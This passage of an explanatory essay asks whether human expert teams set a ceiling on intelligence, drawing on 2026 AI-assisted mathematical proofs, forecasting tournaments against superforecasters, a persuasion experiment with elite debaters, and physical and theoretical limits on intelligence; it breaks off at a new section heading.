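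On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, issued a joint statement about the proof. They certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Dozens of people had independently compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. Several checkers then accepted that file. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

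The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says comparison tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements and independent checkers accepted the whole library, so the generalised result has passed much the same computer checks but lacks the joint certificate. It does not cover every wider family of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a company called Axiom Math announced an extension to some of these on 29 November, but its proof assumes three outside theorems, and other people still have to confirm that it states those theorems correctly.

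### What mathematicians make of the proof

A proof checker can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct. He told the BBC he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

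The original code was much longer than it needed to be. Alpöge said a written version ran to 250,000 pages, and some news reports repeated the figure, but he later apologised and said it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. On 25 November, his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the shorter code with several programs and found no errors.

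Claude wrote all the code in the shorter versions while people gave it direction and advice, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. According to an analysis described in the same article, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original version's code. The rest built the tools the argument needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

People have started to translate the proof into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein has explained the main argument in 15 steps, and two other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both long accounts, and no one has completed an independent human review of either.

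In early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Those rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, so we can infer little from the delay about whether the proof is right.

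The mathematician Eugenia Cheng objects that the result isn't really mathematics. She compares it to building a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering. She has a point if the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it. But the ceiling claim is about what machines can achieve, and a machine still produced the result.

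### Other mathematical results in 2026

In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, to disprove the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. A colleague had suggested the problem. The conjecture says that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test based on its derivatives, another polynomial function can undo it. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and several independent mathematicians have verified the one Alpöge posted, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

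The following month, someone at Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, with much less human guidance. Claude failed to settle the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it improved the proven minimum share of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros that have real part 1/2. Norman Levinson had shown in 1974 that this share is more than a third, and Brian Conrey raised the minimum to two-fifths in 1989. By 2026 it stood at 41.6%, and Claude raised it to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at the company checked the argument, and Claude also produced a version that a computer could check.

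Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches, while the humans offered little more than encouragement. Maynard saw no way for these methods to prove the full hypothesis. Even a share of 100% would not prove it, because there could still be exceptions. In the same sense, non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers, although there are infinitely many perfect squares.

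In September OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's agents addressed a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the problem allows such a force, but finding a flow that loses its smoothness without one would be a stronger result.

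The agents took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. According to ENTER.CO, 10,000 AI systems worked in parallel, at a reported cost of $15 million. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that mathematicians have less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann one, and that critics say OpenAI relied on earlier research more than it acknowledged.

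Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to the programmer Simon Willison. On 20 November they posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times covered the paper.

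On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that was not yet public. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, so the total depends on what one includes. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI cautioned that the results without them could contain errors.

One of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeros all lie at least some fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. Researchers who examined OpenAI's proof found many familiar ideas in it. Keating said that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI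 has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

Companies announce their successes, which makes it hard to know how often their systems fail. FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a better idea because it tests systems on a fixed set of 68 open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (about 3%) within a fixed budget, and 5 (about 7%) over all attempts. No human had solved any of the 68, so even two solutions are more than people had managed, but the model is still far from being able to solve any problem people give it.

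### Tests outside mathematics

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested agents on more open-ended work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

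This is evidence that technical skill doesn't guarantee good research, which also requires choosing informative experiments and drawing sound conclusions. But two case studies can't show how often agents fail, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judges had answered the same questions themselves, so they knew the work well but may have favoured their own approach.

In biology, Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then said that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, human experts already had at least part of the discovery. Open problems are therefore an imperfect test, because a problem can look unsolved when people have made progress on it but haven't published yet. This can also happen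 in mathematics, though a proof at least settles whether the result is correct.

### How much does a solved problem prove?

Open problems are a biased sample because they are the ones people have failed to solve. Suppose two equally able groups each solve 60 of the same 100 problems, and one group's successes are unrelated to the other's. The second group will solve about 24 of the 40 problems the first group missed. On those 40 alone, the second group would look far superior, although the first would do just as well on the problems the second missed. Solving an open problem shows that a machine can do something people hadn't done, but not that it is better overall.

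Developers can also try many problems and announce only the ones their systems solve. This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, people had named it in advance, more than any other mathematical result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

A problem can stay open for a long time without being beyond human ability. If the Riemann hypothesis had a 1% chance of being proved in any given year, it would still have a 19% chance of staying open for 167 years, and people would probably have proved it within another century. At the same rate, the chance of a proof in any particular six weeks is only about 0.1%. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the proof had arrived during six weeks of work with Claude and Claude had made no difference.

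There may also be a human proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is incomplete and has gaps. If he or others can repair it, then humans could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and the machine's advantage was that it helped someone prove it sooner.

The human pool, as defined earlier, is also better organised than any real research community. No group of thousands of number theorists has ever spent ten years working on the Riemann hypothesis under a common plan. Most mathematicians choose their own problems, and many avoid the most famous ones because years of work may produce nothing.

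The reported figures for Navier–Stokes give a rough idea of the difference in effort. If all 10,000 systems ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for 880,000 hours in total. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long, and a thousand mathematicians would need a little over five months. No one has paid a thousand mathematicians to spend five months on a single problem, so we don't know what they would achieve. The comparison also leaves out how quickly each system works.

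The kind of ideas in the Riemann proof matters too. In March Tao said that solving the problem would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that no one had linked before. If the proof mainly connects existing ideas, mathematicians might have found it if the right specialists had worked together. If it contains a new concept, it would be evidence against the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that models trained on human work can only recombine human concepts. Keating thought at first glance that the proof was quite different from OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, but mathematicians will need time to work out what is new in it.

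### Teams, machines alone and machines in general

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a person working with a machine can go beyond what the research community had achieved. Alpöge says he needed Claude, and Claude probably benefited from his guidance. A research version of Claude had tried the problem in August with almost no guidance and failed. The two attempts weren't a controlled comparison, since the model may have improved in between and OpenAI had since published its October results. But Alpöge had prepared for years, and we can't assume someone without his knowledge would have got the same result.

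There is some evidence that machines can do this alone, but it is weaker. Claude improved the result on the zeros after little more than encouragement, raising the proven minimum by more than 25 percentage points. Human mathematicians had raised it by about eight since 1974. People still chose the topic and built the model, and Claude drew on decades of earlier research.

The result still counts despite that reliance on human mathematics. Stepanov's argument was a new way to prove a theorem that André Weil had proved in the 1940s, and we still give Stepanov credit for it. If a mathematician can learn from predecessors and then go beyond them, a machine can do the same.

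These results don't show that machines exceed the combined intelligence of human experts in general. The best ones come from mathematics, where a verifier can check every step in a few hours or days. Understanding AI suggests that the same models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. There are too few studies outside mathematics to tell how large the difference is. A good test would fix a list of open problems from several fields in advance, give human teams and machines the same budget, and report the failures on both sides.

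## Are human groups already near the best possible in some fields?

The Riemann proof and the superhuman Go programs showed that people had much room to improve in mathematics and Go. Other tasks may have much less. No amount of intelligence helps predict the toss of a fair coin, so a child, a thousand experts and a superintelligence would all be right about half the time. If the outcomes of elections, markets and human relationships are partly random in the same way, a good human team may already predict them about as well as any mind could.

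### Where people may have run out of headroom

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made predictions based on this argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks, apart from games like chess, in which human limitations matter so much that AI can far outperform people. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", which is the error that even the best forecaster can't remove because the events are partly random. They believe people already perform close to the limit in these areas.

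Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, above all when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools to help them. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

These conditions make the predictions harder to refute. A machine would have to beat trained people by a meaningful margin, and the hardest opponent would be a team with some simple software. The forecasting prediction is about geopolitics, so success at predicting share prices or sports results would not count directly against it. The persuasion prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, which is harder than changing their opinions.

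In a 2026 post in his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at finding patterns in sparse data, turning them into intuition and explaining them in words. Smith writes that Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but sounds like "a fairly smart normal dude" when he talks about where to get lunch. AI may therefore become better than Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than the most thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant or recommending a film.

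Smith presents this as a possibility, which he first raised in an earlier post. In that post, he listed forecasting, along with mathematics and coding, among the things AI had recently become much better at. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, used forecasting as a main example of a task with little room for improvement. People who agree that some tasks have no room left for improvement can therefore disagree about which ones.

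Smith's 2026 post also quotes François Chollet, an AI researcher who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is almost a perfect sphere, more polishing makes little difference. Chollet accepts that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. Smith replies that people in a group have to explain their ideas to one another, so they can't make full use of a pattern that is too complex to explain. For example, researchers never reduced human language to simple laws, but language models can write fluently. Smith thinks other parts of nature and society may follow "cloud laws" of this kind, which would leave machines plenty of room to surpass people there.

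### The lowest possible forecasting error

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. The score is (f − o)², where f is the probability they gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the event's real chance, given the available information, is q. The forecaster's expected score is then

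q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The last term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals q. The term q(1 − q) remains even for a perfect forecaster.

If 70% of days in a town are dry, forecasters who know nothing else about its weather do best by forecasting a 70% chance of dry weather every day, which gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The forecasts of a crowd that scored 0.22 would typically be about 10 percentage points away from 70%, and correcting them completely would improve its score by only 0.01.

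Now give one forecaster a barometer. On half the days, its reading raises the chance of dry weather to 95%, and on the other half it lowers the chance to 45%. The average is still 70%, but the best possible score is now

½(0.95 × 0.05) + ½(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.1475.

The crowd's score of 0.22 is now far from the best possible score, although neither the crowd nor the weather has changed. In general, new information lowers the best possible score by the variance of the updated probabilities, which here is 0.0625.

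An error that can't be reduced with one set of information might be reducible with more. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained forecasters make nearly perfect use of the facts they read, a machine that read far more could still beat them.

It is hard to tell from forecasters' past results how much they could improve. Suppose 70% of days are dry, and forecasters give a 70% chance of dry weather every day. They are perfectly calibrated, but they couldn't tell from this record that a barometer could help.

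### Chaos makes long forecasts very expensive

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose errors double every two days. If the initial error is e and the largest error we can tolerate is E, the forecast is useful for

T = 2 log₂(E/e) days.

Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and measuring a million times more precisely by about 40. Forecasting an extra year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise, which no increase in intelligence could provide.

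Real weather may be even harder to predict than in the calculation, because small errors in the atmosphere tend to grow faster than large ones. The calculation applies only to detailed forecasts, such as whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July. Anyone can predict that July there will be warmer than January.

Chaos is the best reason to think that some forecasts have a hard limit, but people may still be far from it. Someone with poor instruments and a poor theory may be unable to predict the weather more than two days ahead, which is far short of the limit set by chaos.

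### Are human experts close to the limits of prediction?

Sotala examines this question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), partly in response to the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had argued that limits on prediction also limit how intelligently anyone can act. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think people are near them.

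In his analysis, people become experts by practising, seeing the results, and gradually learning which features of a situation matter. This works well for chess players and weather forecasters, who get quick and clear feedback on similar problems. It works badly for intelligence analysts, who face a new situation each time and may never find out whether they were right. Experts can therefore perform badly either because a field is unpredictable or because it gives them poor feedback, and only unpredictability leaves a machine no room to do better.

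It can be hard to tell whether experts do badly at a task because they lack skill or because the task is impossible. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who study judgement, concluded that the task is impossible. They argued that the 20th century would surely have been different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but no one could have known how.

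Tetlock's later work, the Good Judgment Project, suggests that people have more room to improve when forecasting over shorter periods. Sotala reports that its best participants, the superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. The project's version of the Brier score is twice as large as the one above, so we halve its scores here. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.125 and the other forecasters scored 0.185. If we had seen only the second group, we might have thought 0.185 was the limit. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.035, although they were answering different questions.

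Rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5% also made them less accurate, so differences as small as that between 3% and 4% were informative.

Sotala gives two main reasons why a machine could do better. First, Klein found that people usually imagine how a situation will develop using only about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited, while a computer model can include thousands of variables. Second, a machine could investigate several parts of a question at once and share what it found immediately, whereas members of a human team have to read much of the same material and then write to one another.

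He also points out that biology limits human intelligence for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, and the brain already uses a lot of energy. It would be a strange coincidence if these limits kept people at exactly the point where more intelligence stopped being useful.

Sotala's argument is a good one against a general ceiling, but it is weaker for any single task. For example, people could not predict coin tosses any better even if the birth canal did not limit the size of their brains. As Chollet suggests, a group with notes, computers and a good division of labour can also get around some limits of an individual brain. The argument gives us a reason to expect room for improvement in many fields, but only direct comparisons can show which ones.

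### Forecasting against superforecasters and professional teams

The fairest comparisons use events that haven't happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI beats superforecasters tested it on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have seen those answers in its training data or found them in a search.

ForecastBench avoids this by asking about future events. Its "dataset" questions concern figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) still ranked superforecasters above every model. By July 2026 the institute had changed its assessment in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

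The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models to search for information and make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the overall comparison between this system and superforecasters, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a small real difference could also go undetected.

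The pooled human forecast is a limited baseline. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median forecast from 2024, and they haven't answered the questions the AI systems now face. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for the difficulty of each set of questions, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The baseline is also small. According to *The copier line*, it includes 521 dataset questions but only 57 market questions, though the two kinds count equally in the overall score.

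Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound, given how much teamwork helped in the Good Judgment Project. ForecastBench therefore doesn't compare AI with superforecasters at their best.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A market price combines many people's judgements, so a machine that copied it could match the human pool but not beat it. It isn't clear how much the newer systems copy prices.

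A tournament series called FutureEval provides a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus, which runs it, hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and does the same for about ten of the best bots, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On such a question, the bots' score against the professionals is

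100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the humans gave the outcome 70%, an equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
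| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

In the latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals were still ahead, but by so little that their lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In spring, nine of the ten individual professionals scored higher than every bot, but in summer only four did.

Bots have already come first in other competitions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants predicted outcomes such as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

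The Cup ranked each bot against individual entrants, who were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. It did not rank bots against a team of the best. The scoring also rewarded being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which may favour a program that can follow the news all day. The Cup therefore shows that a bot can beat a large field of human forecasters, but it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about teams.

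### Have forecasters reached the limit?

No test has yet shown AI meaningfully outperforming a trained human team at forecasting, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not been disproved. But it looks much less secure than when they made it. In the following months the professional team won by 20 points, and a year later its lead had almost disappeared.

The close results between people and bots in 2026 have two possible explanations. Both may already be near the best possible scores, or the bots may be passing the human level as they improve. The bots' scores should now level off if the first is true, whereas the second implies that they should soon win clearly. Only later seasons can show which explanation is right.

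Disagreement between two equally accurate teams is a sign that neither side has reached the limit, because the average of their forecasts would be more accurate than either team's own. By Page's identity, averaging improves their Brier score by a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts.

The two teams' forecasts differed in spring 2026. The bots' average score over 99 questions had a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a typical difference of about 18 points on a single question, roughly the difference between forecasts of 70% and 58%. If differences of 12 percentage points were typical, averaging the two teams' forecasts would improve the Brier score by about 0.004. This is a rough estimate of the minimum room for improvement, and such a small minimum is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that little is left to gain.

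Even a small gain can be useful, though. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the price is 60 cents because traders put the chance at 60%. A forecaster who knows the chance is 65% improves on the market's expected Brier score by only 0.0025, but makes an average profit of 5 cents on each contract, or about 8% of the stake. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had earned 6% on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, though that record is too short to rule out luck.

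Bots may also gain from better access to information. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less when a machine can look up so much. Bots also fail to read some web pages that people can, which suggests they haven't reached their own limit.

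Human forecasters also use AI for research, so the human teams in these competitions may already depend partly on machines. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for simple automated tools, but a language model that reads thousands of pages is not a simple tool. AI may have improved both sides, and a team using only the tools of a few years ago might now lose.

The competitions also leave out several kinds of forecast. FutureEval covers business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, so its average doesn't measure geopolitical forecasting alone. Its questions usually resolve within a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

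Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI still trails the best superforecasters at these forecasts, though they are only now preparing a proper test. Even if the experts are right, that doesn't mean people are close to the best possible.

### Persuasion against debate champions and canvassers

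Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. For comparison, some participants instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

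The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to some of the world's best debaters. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top 10% of entrants in a separate persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy topics by vote, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations.

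| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Practice against the AI did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could talk to the AI, study their old conversations and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they changed opinions by 9.7 points, the best human result, but the AI in the same experiment changed them by 4.1 points more. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

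Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could provide more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, so greater persuasiveness did not necessarily mean better arguments.

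The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effects were temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

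These experiments contradict the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least when one person is typing to a stranger. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned acts against a person's own interests. Changing your mind about a policy needn't harm you, and although giving a few pence to charity costs you something, many people are glad to do it. No one in the study tried to talk participants into a decision that would seriously hurt them.

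The experiments don't compare AI with a human team either, because every conversation had one persuader. A team might help a lot, since the human persuaders' main problem was speed. At the debaters' pace, one person would need more than eight minutes to write a message as long as the AI's. Six people splitting it could finish in about a minute and a half, if they quickly agreed how to divide it. With copy and paste, which the researchers disabled, they could also use replies prepared in advance.

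### Everyday judgement

No comparable experiment has tested Smith's conjecture about everyday judgement. A researcher could give a panel of thoughtful people and an AI the same information about a stranger, ask each to recommend films, and record how much the stranger enjoyed them. The stranger's mood would limit how well either could do. If the stranger might give the same film three stars one week and four the next, no adviser could predict the rating exactly.

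More information might still help, as it does in weather forecasting. Sotala cites a 2015 study in which computers used people's Facebook likes to predict their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. People get a lot of everyday practice at judging their friends' characters. But the computers and the friends had different information, so the friends may have judged well from what they knew.

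## Which limits on intelligence are known, and do any lie near the human level?

Chance and chaos limit how well anyone can predict particular events. Other limits, from mathematics, physics and computer science, apply to every mind and every task. These general limits support the ceiling claim only if they would stop machines close to the combined level of human experts.

### The best possible agent

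*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whereas most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and rewards. A game, an exam and a laboratory can all be environments.

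In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one is right only 18% of the time, while guessing two is right 81% of the time. A player who notices the bias and changes the guess does well in both environments, and so is more intelligent in this sense than one who always guesses one.

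Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

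Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them would score 0.25. An agent that earned 0.4, 0.8 and 1 would score only about 0.23, although its unweighted average is much higher.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions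 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to arbitrary weights applies here too.

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works like this:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives the simpler ones more weight.
2. After each observation, it updates the probability of every hypothesis according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened.
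3. It then works out the consequences of its possible actions under all the hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward.

AIXI is the best agent only on average. A chess champion could beat it in its first game, because it would start without knowing the rules.

No one can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program for every environment would require knowing which programs eventually produce an answer, and no computer can work that out in every case. The measure has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. According to Genewein and colleagues, existing programs approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it.

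The same theory implies a limit on how efficiently anything can learn from data. Suppose the shortest program behind a series of yes-or-no events is K bits long. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed that an ideal predictor's squared errors over an endless series total at most about 0.35K. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 350, so the predictor can make only a limited number of large errors. Human scientists presumably need more data than this ideal, but no one has measured how much more.

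Therefore no agent, human or machine, can score higher than AIXI. But no one has calculated a score for one person, let alone for a thousand experts, so we don't know how far below this limit they are.

### What physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³. At room temperature (300 K), this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. With the same power, a computer at that temperature could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

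Estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower, though they vary widely. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. If each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would still allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, or 7,000 times as many.

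Existing chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, so this margin is theoretical. But a machine can use much more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Landauer's limit also falls at lower temperatures, and it applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could reverse each of its steps might avoid most of this energy use.

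Physics also limits how fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute and how much information fits in a given space. The limit on signal speed is far above the human level too, since light travels about three million times faster than a signal in a fast nerve fibre.

These limits apply to the number of steps in a computation, and we can't infer from them how much a mind could do with those steps. For example, adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes 999,999 additions, but you can get the same sum by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result. Similarly, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

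### Problems that no mind can solve quickly

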